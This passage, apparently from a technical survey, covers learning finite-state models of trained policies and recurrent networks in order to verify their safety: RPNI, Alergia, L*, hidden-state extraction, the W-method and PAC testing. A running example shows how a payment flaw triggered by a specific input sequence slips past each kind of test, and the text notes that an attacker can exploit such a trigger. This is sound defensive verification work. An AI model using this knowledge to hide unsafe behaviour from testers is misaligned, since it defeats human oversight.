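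RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992, is a greedy algorithm that works outwards from the root of the tree and tries to merge each node with a state it has already kept. Merging two nodes forces their successors on the same symbol to merge too, and so on down the tree. If this puts two different outputs on one transition, RPNI undoes the merge and tries the next state. A node that can't merge with any of them becomes a new state. The original algorithm learns a DFA from accepted and rejected words, but the same procedure works on the outputs of a Mealy machine.

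RPNI builds a 14-node prefix tree from five recorded runs of the payment policy: nr, arr, aar, anr and rrar. The node a can't merge with the root, because the policy pays on r after a but refuses r at the root, so a becomes a second state. Every other node merges into one of these two states, and RPNI returns the safe-looking two-state machine. With the run rrrr added, RPNI finds the true four states but misses three of their transitions, because no run uses them.

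RPNI merges two states whenever the data don't forbid it. If the logs had contained aanr instead of aar, it would have merged aa with the root, and the machine would treat a second approval as cancelling the first. L* makes the same kind of guess when two rows agree, but it can then test the guess with an equivalence query, while RPNI has only its data. If the data include a characteristic sample, meaning enough runs to block every wrong merge, RPNI finds the exact smallest machine in polynomial time. However, there is no way to tell from the logs alone whether they include one.

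Finding the smallest machine that fits arbitrary data is much harder. E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that deciding whether a DFA with a given number of states fits a set of accepted and rejected words is NP-complete (reported in Garat, da Silva and Iturbide, *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms*, 2024). No known method solves such problems efficiently in general, which is why RPNI uses greedy merging.

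### Learning without negative examples

RPNI needs the rejected words. With accepted words only, no merge ever produces a conflict, so RPNI collapses the whole tree into a single state that accepts everything. Other algorithms can't fully avoid this problem either. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every regular language in the limit from positive examples alone. In his setting, a learner receives an endless list of a language's words, in any order, and revises its guess after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if it eventually settles on the right guess for good.

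To see why, suppose some learner could. If we show it r repeatedly, it must eventually guess the language {r}. If we then show it rr as well, it must eventually guess {r, rr}, and we can continue with rrr and so on. The full sequence of examples is a valid presentation of the infinite language of all words made of r's, which is also regular, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on that language.

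How much this affects a policy depends on what the logs record. If they contain the policy's outputs and the policy is deterministic, every output is also a negative example, since a logged refusal rules out a payment after the same history. Gold's result applies fully to logs that list only which events occurred. If no run contains four requests in a row, we can't tell from such logs whether the system never produces them or nobody has seen it happen yet.

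### Alergia and random policies

Frequencies can partly replace negative examples. If a machine predicts that an event will follow half of all visits to a state, but the event never follows in 1,000 visits, the machine is almost certainly wrong. Alergia, published by Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina in 1994, applies this idea to state merging. It counts how often the runs reach each node of the prefix tree and how often they continue from there with each symbol. It merges two nodes if their frequencies are close enough to have come from the same state.

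Say that the runs reach one node t₁ times and continue with a certain symbol x₁ times, and that the counts for another node are t₂ and x₂. Using a bound by Wassily Hoeffding on how far an observed frequency strays from the true one, Alergia treats the nodes as compatible if

|x₁/t₁ − x₂/t₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂)

for every symbol, and if their successors pass the same test all the way down. The analyst chooses α. A smaller value makes the test more lenient, which leads to more merging and a smaller machine. To learn an MDP, one compares the frequencies of the outputs separately for each input.

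The Hoeffding test is lenient. With α = 0.05 and 100 visits to each node, it allows frequencies to differ by up to 27 percentage points. If the policy paid 50 times out of 100 at one node and 65 times out of 100 at the other, the test would merge them. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if both nodes behaved alike, would keep them apart, because its statistic for these figures is 4.6 and the 5% threshold is 3.84.

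The choice of test matters a great deal for rare unsafe actions. Suppose the policy never makes an unapproved payment in one state but makes one per thousand requests in another. The Hoeffding test needs about 7.4 million visits to each state to separate them, while the chi-squared test needs only about 10,000. If the states are merged, the machine still includes the unsafe payment, but it averages the payment's probability over both states and no longer shows which histories lead to it. However, at the 5% level the chi-squared test wrongly splits about one in twenty pairs of nodes that represent the same state, and a large prefix tree involves thousands of comparisons.

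### Choosing a method and a tool

Active learning is the better choice if one can reset the policy and feed it any input sequence. Resetting a network alone only requires clearing its memory, but resetting an agent that sends emails or moves money means resetting everything it has touched, which usually requires a sandbox. Some learners don't need resets. Kruger and colleagues mention one that works from a single long run plus a few equivalence queries, provided that every state of the machine can reach every other. The learner has to be passive if only logs exist, and may have to be if queries are possible but slow, as with Faghihi's autopilot.

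The choice between queries and recorded runs can also depend on whether the controller needs to be probabilistic. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) had full access to their recurrent policies and a fast simulator, but they sampled runs and gave them to Alergia because they wanted probabilistic controllers.

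In active learning, an analyst can still use recorded runs by checking each hypothesis against them before doing any other tests. Any disagreement is a counterexample found without new queries. LearnLib has a ready-made component for this check.

LearnLib and AALpy are the main tools, and Frohme and colleagues, who develop LearnLib, know of no other that is actively maintained. A comparison by Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026), in *A research agenda for active automata learning*, lists these features as of April 2025, among others:

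| | AALpy | LearnLib |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | Java |
| Deterministic machines | DFA, Mealy, Moore | DFA, Mealy, Moore |
| Probabilistic machines | Markov chains, MDPs, stochastic Mealy machines | none |
| Active learners | L*, Kearns–Vazirani, L#, a stochastic L* | L*, Kearns–Vazirani, TTT, L# |
| Passive learners | RPNI, Alergia | RPNI |

For most trained policies, AALpy is the more natural starting point because it runs in Python, as neural networks usually do, and can handle random policies. LearnLib suits a deterministic policy that is slow to run better, since it can spread queries over several copies of the system and includes the TTT algorithm for long counterexamples.

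## Extracting automata from the hidden state of recurrent networks

L* and RPNI use only a policy's inputs and outputs. If the policy is a recurrent network, an analyst can often also read its hidden state, the vector of numbers that serves as its memory. When a symbol x arrives, the network replaces its current vector h with a new vector f(h, x), which determines the output. A recurrent network is therefore already a state machine, but two histories almost never lead to exactly the same vector, so it has about as many states as there are histories. To get a finite machine, the analyst has to decide which vectors count as the same state.

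Early work found evidence that the vectors form natural groups. In 1989, Cleeremans and colleagues showed that when a simple recurrent network learns a regular language, its vectors cluster in a way that resembles a DFA. Casey proved in 1996 that any network which robustly models a regular language must organise its vectors to match the language's automaton, as *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts. Neither result gives a method for finding the groups in a given network.

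### Dividing the space into a grid

In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles proposed dividing the range of each hidden value into q equal intervals. This turns the space into a grid of cells, and every cell the network visits becomes a state. Their algorithm starts from the initial vector, feeds the network each possible symbol separately, and records which cell each resulting vector falls into. It repeats this breadth-first, continuing only from the first vector to reach each cell. That vector determines the cell's output and all its transitions.

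Suppose the payment policy's network had a single hidden value, which is 0 in state U0, 0.35 in U1, 0.7 in U2 and 1 in A. The choice of q then decides what the extracted machine looks like:

| Intervals | States that share a cell | Extracted machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | U0 with U1, U2 with A | Two states, never pays without approval |
| 3 | U2 with A | Three states, pays the third request in a row |
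| 4 | None | Four states, exact |

With two intervals, the first request moves the hidden value from 0 to 0.35. That is still in the starting cell, so the search stops and misses the flaw. With three intervals, the machine has a spurious violation, because the real policy refuses the third request.

A finer grid avoids both errors, but dividing each of d hidden values into q intervals produces q^d cells. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight hidden values, where two intervals per value give 256 cells. With 50 hidden values, which is small for a modern network, two intervals per value give 2^50 cells, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

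Weiss and colleagues tried the grid with two intervals on networks that had learned random languages with ten-state DFAs. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, and the machines often had more than 60,000 states. Most words of length 1,000 reached a missing transition. On the remaining words, the machines often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but this may only mean that nearly every vector was in its own cell.

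### Clustering the vectors that occur

Most of the grid's cells are in regions that the network never visits. Clustering avoids these by starting from a sample of vectors produced as the network processes real words. The usual algorithm, k-means, sorts them into k groups around k centres, and each group becomes a state. The resulting machines are much smaller than the grid's, but the analyst has to choose k beforehand. K-means can also merge rare states with more common ones, because it puts its centres where the sample is dense. If two refused requests in a row are rare in the payment data, for example, U2 may well share a cluster with a more common state.

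In a 2022 extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues compared extraction methods on 180 networks, half LSTMs and half GRUs, two common designs with learned gates that control what the network keeps in memory. For k-means, they tried seven values of k from 1 to 31 on each network and kept the machine that agreed best with the network on a test set. On GRUs that had learned five-state languages, agreement was essentially perfect. On LSTMs, average agreement on words of length 50 ranged from 66% to 97%, depending on the network's size and the language. Weiss and colleagues do not explain why the two designs differed.

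*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which the network's design also matters. Clustering gave a stable automaton in 8 of 10 attempts with second-order networks, 6 of 10 with LSTMs and 5 of 10 with plain recurrent networks. A second-order network has a separate weight for each combination of a current hidden value, an input symbol and a next hidden value, so its weights can encode a transition table directly. Much of the early research used such networks, so its success is a poor guide to how extraction works on the LSTMs and GRUs people use now.

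With both grids and clusters, the analyst fixes the partition before extraction starts, and nothing in the procedure reveals when a cell is too coarse. The analyst can only repeat the extraction with other settings and keep the result that performs best on a test set.

### Comparing two hypotheses

Weiss and colleagues (2018) use L* to build the machine, and they partition the hidden state space only to answer L*'s equivalence queries. The partition starts as a single cell, and a cell is split only after the network's outputs show that it is too coarse.

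Each equivalence query compares the hypothesis from L* with the machine that Omlin and Giles's exploration would produce from the current partition. If the two differ on a word, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running the network on that word shows which.

The algorithm explores both machines in parallel. It feeds words to the network breadth-first and records, for every cell, which state of the hypothesis the same word leads to. L* always proposes a minimal machine, in which no two states are equivalent. If the two descriptions agree, each cell must therefore match exactly one state of the hypothesis. (Several cells may match the same state, since the partition can be finer than it needs to be.) The exploration can run into two kinds of conflict:

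- A classification conflict occurs when the network accepts a word that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. This word is a counterexample for L*.
- A clustering conflict occurs when two words u and v lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. Some continuation s separates those states, so the hypothesis gives different answers on us and vs, while the partition implies the same answer for both. The algorithm runs the network on the two words. If the hypothesis is wrong about either, that word is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the cell is too coarse, and the algorithm splits it and starts exploring again.

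The algorithm splits a cell by fitting a support-vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The boundary separates the vector that caused the conflict from the vectors that reached the cell earlier. Each split adds one cell, however many hidden values the network has. If the boundary fails to separate all the vectors, a later conflict can trigger another split.

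The network with one hidden value shows how the method works and how it can fail. The method needs yes/no answers, so we say the network accepts a history if it would pay a request that came next. L* first proposes the two-state machine of the correct policy. The partition starts with one cell, which contains both the initial value 0 and the value 1 that follows an approval. These values match different states of the hypothesis, which is a clustering conflict. The network rejects the empty history and accepts a, which agrees with the hypothesis, so the partition is too coarse and the algorithm splits the cell at 0.5. When it explores again, a request leads to 0.35, which is in the low cell and matches the right state, so the search doesn't continue from there. The algorithm finds no more conflicts and accepts the two-state machine, which doesn't have the network's flaw.

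The two descriptions agree here, but both are wrong. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement doesn't guarantee that either description is equivalent to the network, and black-box tests have since refuted some machines that the method had accepted.

Two precautions make early acceptance less likely. The first split is much more aggressive than the later ones. It cuts the space along the ten hidden values that differ most between the conflicting vectors, which gives about a thousand cells. The algorithm also checks some extra words, such as 100 random ones of up to ten symbols, before it accepts anything. When Weiss and colleagues removed both precautions, most extractions ended with about two states, and agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%.

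For the payment network, 100 such random words would have about a 75% chance of including a counterexample. If they did, L* would find all four states, and two more clustering conflicts would put the values 0.35 and 0.7 each in its own cell. But if the flaw appeared only after ten refusals, the random words would almost certainly miss it.

### What the experiments found

The standard benchmark for extraction is the Tomita grammars, seven languages over a two-letter alphabet whose DFAs have at most five states. One consists of all words without three zeros in a row. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for all seven in under two seconds each. The result is less impressive because L* also recovered all seven, in about ten seconds per grammar, when they answered its equivalence queries with only random words.

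They then trained 54 networks on random languages of varying size and gave each extraction 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the method settled on exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The extended version covers 180 networks, and those that had learned their languages perfectly were the easiest to extract from. Their extracted machines agreed with them on every sampled word. The smallest LSTMs trained on ten-state languages were the hardest. They were right about 91% of the time, and their extracted machines averaged 68 states and agreed with them on 88% of long words. The largest LSTMs had ten times as many hidden values, but they had learned the ten-state languages perfectly, and the machines extracted from them had exactly ten states.

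Partitioning the hidden state helps most when the important words are hard to find by chance. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. No DFA can do this for unlimited nesting, but a DFA can do it up to a fixed depth. They gave L* 400 seconds per network, answering its equivalence queries once with the partition and once with random words. The agreement figures are for the networks' training sets:

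| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, partition | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Agreement, random words | 87.12% | 94.19% |
| Greatest nesting depth, partition | 8 | 8 |
| Greatest nesting depth, random words | 2 | 3 |

Random strings of letters and parentheses rarely contain balanced nesting, so the random search soon stopped finding counterexamples. Nearly every counterexample from the partition-based search was a short, clean word that nested one level deeper than the last. Near the end, the partition-based search also found an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its 44,000 training words.

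Another network, an LSTM, had learned to recognise simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and it went on to find several similar mistakes. But it never extracted a usable DFA. After 178 seconds, L* produced one with 134 states that agreed with the network on the training set only about as often as chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA can represent this network's behaviour.

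More computing time doesn't help much when a network has learned its language badly. The extended version includes 40 such networks, with test accuracy of 74% to 79%. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average size of the extracted machines from about 125 states to about 790, but their agreement with the networks on long words rose by only three to five percentage points. Most of the time went into L*'s observation table. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, whereas each of the longest extractions spent over five minutes on a single update of the hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a more efficient learner such as TTT might do better.

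A failed extraction is still useful for a safety check, because the network has been run on every counterexample. If the network's output on one is unsafe, the violation is real even if the extracted machine is inaccurate. However, if extraction times out and the resulting machine passes the check, that is very weak evidence that the network is safe.

### Merging histories with similar vectors

One can also use the hidden state with recorded runs. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, build a prefix tree, as RPNI does, and label each node with the network's answer and its hidden vector. They merge two nodes if the network gives the same answer at both and the vectors point in nearly the same direction:

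cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ,

where κ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01. Finally, a standard algorithm reduces the result to the smallest equivalent DFA.

The condition on the vectors can prevent the wrong merges that RPNI makes when the data have gaps. Even if no run of the payment policy included a request right after aa, the network's vector after aa would normally resemble its vector after a, so this method would merge those two histories.

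Setting κ too low is much safer than setting it too high. On one Tomita grammar, κ = 0.5 merged so many nodes that the resulting DFA accepted only the empty word. A very low κ left many redundant states, but the final reduction removed them. With 300 words of length ten per grammar, the method recovered the correct automaton for six of the seven grammars every time, and for the seventh in three of five attempts. k-means also succeeded on the first six but was close to chance on the seventh. As in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues, the networks had learned their grammars perfectly, so these results don't show how well the method works on a network that hasn't.

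### Why longer training makes extraction easier

Merrill and Tsilivis noticed that extraction kept getting easier after their networks reached perfect accuracy, which took one or two passes through the training data. For one of the harder grammars, extracting the correct automaton took far fewer words after 20 passes than after two. On most grammars, the number of states before the final reduction also tended to fall as training continued. Mali and colleagues saw the same effect with clustering. When they stopped training soon after the networks reached perfect accuracy, their success rate fell from 6 to 4 out of 10 for LSTMs and from 5 to 3 for plain recurrent networks.

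As a tentative explanation, Merrill and Tsilivis suggest saturation. The weights keep growing during training, and large weights push the hidden values of their networks towards the limits of −1 and 1. If all d values were exactly at a limit, the network could have at most 2^d different vectors and would be a finite automaton. They also prove that merging is correct for a nearly saturated network. If each vector, scaled to length one, is within ε of its saturated version, two vectors that pass the similarity test belong to the same state of the saturated network whenever

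√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε).

For 100 hidden values and κ = 0.01, this requires an ε below about 0.03.

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a network to report whether it had seen an odd or even number of ones, using only sequences of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every history. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged for the automaton to be finite, the network suddenly became correct on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

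They trace the merging to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Suppose two histories have nearby vectors and need the same outputs from then on, and the network already handles one correctly. The easiest way to fix the other is to move its vector towards the first one's. Their analysis finds that two histories merge only if they need the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and that merging also requires enough data and small enough initial weights. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met the condition on outputs. The hidden values in this network had no upper limit, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

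This theory fits the finding that extraction works well on well-trained networks and badly on the rest. A network that never reaches the merging phase has memorised a tree, so it contains no small machine to extract. The theory also suggests how training can build a flaw into a small machine. If every run of four requests in the payment data ended in a payment, training could lead the network to merge the history rrr with a, and the resulting machine would be small, easy to extract and unsafe. Some redundant states remain even after successful training, so a final reduction is still necessary.

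### Networks with numeric outputs

A DFA has no place for a network that outputs a probability or a score. A weighted finite automaton can represent one. It has a row vector α of initial weights, a matrix A_x for every symbol x and a column vector β of final weights, and it gives the word x₁x₂…xₙ the value

α · A_x₁ · A_x₂ ⋯ A_xₙ · β.

After each symbol, the automaton is in a weighted mixture of its states. A DFA is the special case where one state has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

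In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues use regression to learn a function that maps each of the network's hidden vectors to a mixture of the automaton's states instead of a single state. A weighted version of L* builds the automaton, and the learned function helps find counterexamples, defined here as words on which the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least 0.05. The search prioritizes words whose mixtures are far from those of words it has already tried.

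Okudono and colleagues tested this on LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1. When the training words were sampled uniformly, the extracted automata typically had an error of about 0.02. A plain breadth-first search for counterexamples was as accurate and took about as long, so using the hidden state gave no advantage. It did help when the training data excluded certain patterns, such as a letter that returns after a different one. In those tests, the version that explored least was the most accurate. The team suspects that the network behaves unpredictably on the excluded patterns and that learning from them makes the automaton worse. Exploring less makes sense when accuracy is measured on words like those in the training data, as it was here, but a safety check also has to cover unfamiliar inputs.

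Weighted automata are also harder to check than DFAs. Their weights can be negative, so they generally aren't Markov chains and a probabilistic model checker can't use them directly. Azaria Paz showed in 1971 that even when the weights are probabilities, no algorithm can decide in general whether some word has a value above a given threshold. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* in 2019 to extract deterministic weighted automata from any black-box language model. Each history leads to a single state in these automata, which makes the product with a property automaton straightforward again.

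A simpler option is to turn the probabilities into yes/no answers. For recurrent language models, Weiss and colleagues accept a sequence if the model gave every token in it, and the end of the sequence, a probability of at least t. This lets them extract an ordinary DFA. If the same method is applied to a policy, the extracted machine omits every action with a probability below t, so t has to be lower than the rate of unsafe actions one will tolerate.

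### Numeric inputs, nested inputs and networks built for extraction

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend these methods to inputs and languages that a DFA can't handle. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) apply state merging to networks that read decimal numbers. Each transition is labeled with an interval of numbers instead of a symbol, and each state has a box that contains all the hidden vectors merged into it. They tested the method on a version of the Tomita grammars in which negative numbers stand for one letter and all other numbers stand for the second. The extracted automata had one to four states and agreed completely with the networks. The analyst has to supply a partition of the inputs. Splitting the numbers at zero is enough for these languages, but for a real policy, finding the partition is much of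 the work.

For nested inputs such as parentheses or program code, a single grammar can replace a series of ever larger DFAs. Barbot and colleagues (2021) searched the hidden states of recurrent networks for counterexamples in order to extract visibly pushdown grammars, which match every opening symbol with a closing one. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) replaces this search with random sampling, so the method doesn't need the hidden state and also works on transformers.

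They also found a gap in the earlier method, which assumes that the network rejects every badly nested input and never runs the network on one. It would therefore have missed the unbalanced word that Weiss and colleagues' GRU accepted. When da Silva and Yovine included badly nested inputs for one small transformer trained on balanced parentheses, the learned automaton grew from 2 states to 53. The two-state automaton was accurate for well-formed inputs, but an attacker could also send badly nested ones.

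Another approach is to design the network so that its states are easy to separate. In 2019, Wang and Niepert proposed a recurrent network whose training pushes it to move between a finite number of learned states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* also changes the network's architecture and training, to make it easier to extract accurate machines that turn one string into another. Control policies with a quantised bottleneck take the same approach by forcing the hidden state into a limited set of values. All of these methods require control over training, so they can't help someone check a network that already exists.

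## Testing whether the learned machine is complete

A learner stops when its search finds no more counterexamples, so the finished machine is only as trustworthy as that search. L* assumes a perfect teacher, but for trained networks in general, the search can only approximate one.

If the tester can only run the policy and the longest test word has m symbols, a policy could match the hypothesis for the first m events, do something else afterwards, and still pass every test. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that for every finite test suite, one can construct a wrong machine that passes it.

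### What an exact answer would take

Even with access to the weights, no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent language model with ReLU units and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give all words the same probabilities. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved this in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. These language models give each word a probability by predicting one symbol after another, and their ReLU units replace negative values with zero.

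The proof turns this question into the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for all programs. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag later showed that a recurrent network can run any program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Marzouk and de la Higuera build such a network over a single letter, *a*. While the program runs, the network assigns probability one half to another *a* and one half to the end of the word. If the program halts, one hidden value jumps from 0 to 1, and the probability of another *a* rises to two thirds. A one-state automaton that always assigns one half to each option therefore matches the network if and only if the program never halts.

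No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent. It is also undecidable in general whether such a network gives at least one word in a regular language a probability above a chosen threshold. Checking a safety property is this same problem when the regular language contains the property's bad prefixes.

These results need hidden values of unlimited precision, because a program's memory can grow without limit. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), a recurrent network on real hardware with D hidden values of b bits each is a finite automaton with at most 2^(bD) states. Equivalence is then decidable by searching the product of this automaton and the hypothesis. But for 50 hidden values of 32 bits, the bound is 2^1600, which has 482 digits.

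Limiting the length of the words also makes the question decidable, because only finitely many words remain. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking equivalence up to length m is still EXP-hard for their ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from very large values of m, because the input contains m as a binary number and thirty digits can represent a length of a billion. When m is small, one can try every word. Three symbols make 531,441 words of length twelve, which a small recurrent network can process in minutes. Twenty symbols, one for each tool an agent might call, make about 4 × 10¹⁵ words of the same length.

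Approximate answers are hard too. Suppose a network reads n bits as the truth values of n variables and accepts exactly when they satisfy a given list of conditions, each on three of the variables. The network differs from a one-state DFA that rejects everything if and only if some truth values satisfy the whole list. Deciding whether such values exist is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard.

Marzouk and de la Higuera use 3-SAT in a similar way to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the network and the automaton assign any word up to a given length probabilities that differ by more than a constant c. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore decide this unless P equals NP. In their construction, the automaton encodes the conditions, and the network has no memory and needs only two bits per value, so the result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks of finite precision.

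Without the length limit, the same question is decidable for networks whose word probabilities add up to one. An algorithm lists words until they account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each model. Each remaining word then has a probability of at most c in both models, so none can produce a difference larger than c. The algorithm always finishes, but there is no limit on how long it takes.

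This distance would be a poor measure of safety even if it were easy to compute. With three equally likely symbols, any given twenty-symbol word has a probability of about one in 3.5 billion. The automaton could therefore rule out many long words that the network allows, and the difference on each would still be far below a c of 0.01.

### The W-method

Tests can prove that the learned machine is exactly equivalent to the policy if one assumes a limit on the number of states in the policy. The standard method is the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed in the 1970s. It builds a test suite from the learned machine alone. If the policy has no more states than the learned machine, the suite has polynomial size, and a policy that passes it gives the same outputs as the learned machine on every input sequence (*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, 2026).

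Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, set out the general version, for a black box with up to k more states than the hypothesis. The suite contains all words of the form

P · I^(≤k+1) · W.

P contains an access word for each state of the hypothesis, I^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of at most k + 1 symbols, and W is a set of suffixes that distinguishes any two states of the hypothesis.

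The two-state payment hypothesis has the access words ε and a, and the suffix r alone separates its states. For k = 0, the access words followed by at most one symbol are ε, n, a, r, an, aa and ar. These seven words form a transition cover, meaning they take every transition of the hypothesis at least once. Appending r to each gives seven tests. For a larger k, up to k arbitrary symbols go between the cover and the suffix, which multiplies the number of tests by 1 + 3 + … + 3^k.

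| Extra states assumed | Tests | Distinct tests | Finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | no |
| 1 | 28 | 22 | no |
| 2 | 91 | 67 | yes |
| 10 | 620,011 | 442,867 | yes |

The columns differ because the construction produces some words more than once. The true policy has four states, two more than the hypothesis, so the guarantee begins at k = 2. The word rrrr also enters the suite at k = 2 and is the only one of the 67 distinct tests that fails.

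In the proof that the W-method works, the middle part needs up to k symbols to reach every state and one more to take each transition out of it. Here, the policy responds differently to r after ε than after a, so these two words lead to different states. If the policy has at most two more states, at most two further symbols are enough to reach each of them, and r and rr do so. The extra symbol then takes each transition, and the suffix checks where it has led. After rr, the extra symbol r leads to A, and the suffix r produces a payment that the hypothesis doesn't predict.

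Each additional assumed state multiplies the number of tests by about the size of the alphabet. For a hypothesis with 50 states, 20 symbols and k = 2, the formula gives at least 421,050 tests. Running them on a policy that takes one second per run would take almost five days. The time per run often matters more than the size of the machine. In his thesis *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) reports that learning a three-state model of a real network protocol took about 260 seconds, while learning a simulated machine with 2,000 states took about one second.

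The more serious problem is the assumed limit on the number of states. Muškardin points out that a specification with ten states doesn't limit the implementation to ten, because bugs add states. For trained networks the difference can be enormous, and although finite precision does limit the number of states, that limit is too large to be useful. If the payment policy gave in only after twelve refusals, it would have thirteen states, eleven more than the hypothesis. It would still pass all 442,867 distinct tests for k = 10, so the results wouldn't reveal that the assumption was wrong.

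### Cheaper suites

Recent work reduces the number of tests by making further assumptions about the system. In their 2024 paper, Kruger and colleagues omit symbols that seem to do nothing from the middle part of each test. Their example is a coffee machine with a tea button that never dispenses tea. For one hypothesis and k = 2, the full suite has 112 tests. Omitting the tea and espresso buttons, which have no effect in that hypothesis, reduces this to 12.

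A machine that gave a free coffee after three presses of the tea button would pass those 12 tests. Kruger and colleagues therefore run several test suites side by side, each with its own assumption, and gradually favour the ones that have found counterexamples. The gain was limited on small and medium-sized models, but the method learned large industrial models that previously could not be learned.

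*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* uses knowledge about errors instead. For example, after a network connection has closed, every further message produces an error, so a test can stop at the first one. If the analyst also knows which words lead to errors, many tests become unnecessary. In a toy version of the TLS security protocol, the number of tests falls from seven to one. In the experiments, limited knowledge reduced the effort of learning about tenfold, and strong knowledge reduced it by several orders of magnitude.

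These savings suit inputs that cannot physically occur, such as a car that jumps from one place to another. But if the analyst mistook an ordinary refusal for a final error, the test rrrr would stop after its first symbol, and the payment flaw would never appear.

### Random words with a PAC guarantee

Random sampling needs no assumption about the number of states. The tester draws words from a fixed distribution, runs the policy on them and compares its outputs with those of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the words from this distribution, the chance that q independent words reveal no error is below (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq).

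Each new equivalence query is another opportunity to accept a bad machine by luck. To keep the total risk below δ, the tester allows a risk of δ/2^i at the i-th query, because these risks add up to at most δ. Solving for the number of words gives Angluin's formula, which Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, apply to ordinary programs:

qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2), rounded up.

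If the policy and the hypothesis agree on all these words, the machine has a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of words from the distribution. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 369 words at the first query and 993 at the tenth. For ε = δ = 0.0005, the first query takes about 16,600 words. The number of words needed at a given query doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the alphabet.

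This works well for the payment flaw. About one in ten random words of twenty symbols contains an unapproved payment, so 369 such words will almost certainly expose it. If only a run of twelve specific symbols exposed the flaw, the chance of that run starting at any given position would be 3⁻¹², or about 2 in a million. A word of twenty symbols has nine possible starting positions, so the chance per word would be about 17 in a million. A test with 369 words would miss the flaw more than 99% of the time, and one with 16,600 words would still miss it about three times out of four.

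The PAC verdict would still be correct, since an error rate of 17 in a million is far below 0.0005, but an attacker who knows the twelve symbols can send them every time.

Chen and colleagues describe a more extreme case from software. If a program takes a certain branch only when two 64-bit inputs are both zero, random inputs reach it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. They replaced random inputs with a concolic tester, a tool that analyses the program's code and chooses inputs that reverse one decision after another. A PAC guarantee still holds, but it now bounds the probability that another run of the same tester would find an error.

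A neural network has no such branches for a tool to reverse, but the analyst can still choose the distribution of test words. Suppose each symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. Then about one word in ten starts with twelve requests in a row, and 369 words are more than enough to find a flaw that twelve requests trigger. The guarantee then covers repetitive traffic but implies little about ordinary traffic, so an analyst who cares about both has to sample from both. A trigger of twelve mixed symbols remains hard to find under either distribution.

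### Tests that start from the hypothesis

Uniform sampling also does not use what the learner has found out about the policy. If a state is hard to reach by chance, random words rarely test what happens after it, even when the learner already knows a word that leads there. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues instead used the hypothesis to direct the tests.

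The paper's main method, random-W, runs the same number of tests for each state of the hypothesis. Each test consists of the state's access word, a random sequence of symbols, and a suffix that separates some of the known states. Random-W replaces the exhaustive middle part of the W-method with a random sample, so it lacks the W-method's guarantee but remains practical as the machine grows.

They compared it with PAC sampling and with the white-box check of the hidden state by Weiss and colleagues. All three methods used L* and had 500 seconds per network. The networks, each with two hidden layers of 50 units, had learned the Tomita grammars and made no mistakes on their training and validation data. These are the sizes of the final machines, from one representative run per grammar:

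| Tomita grammar | White-box check | PAC sampling | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
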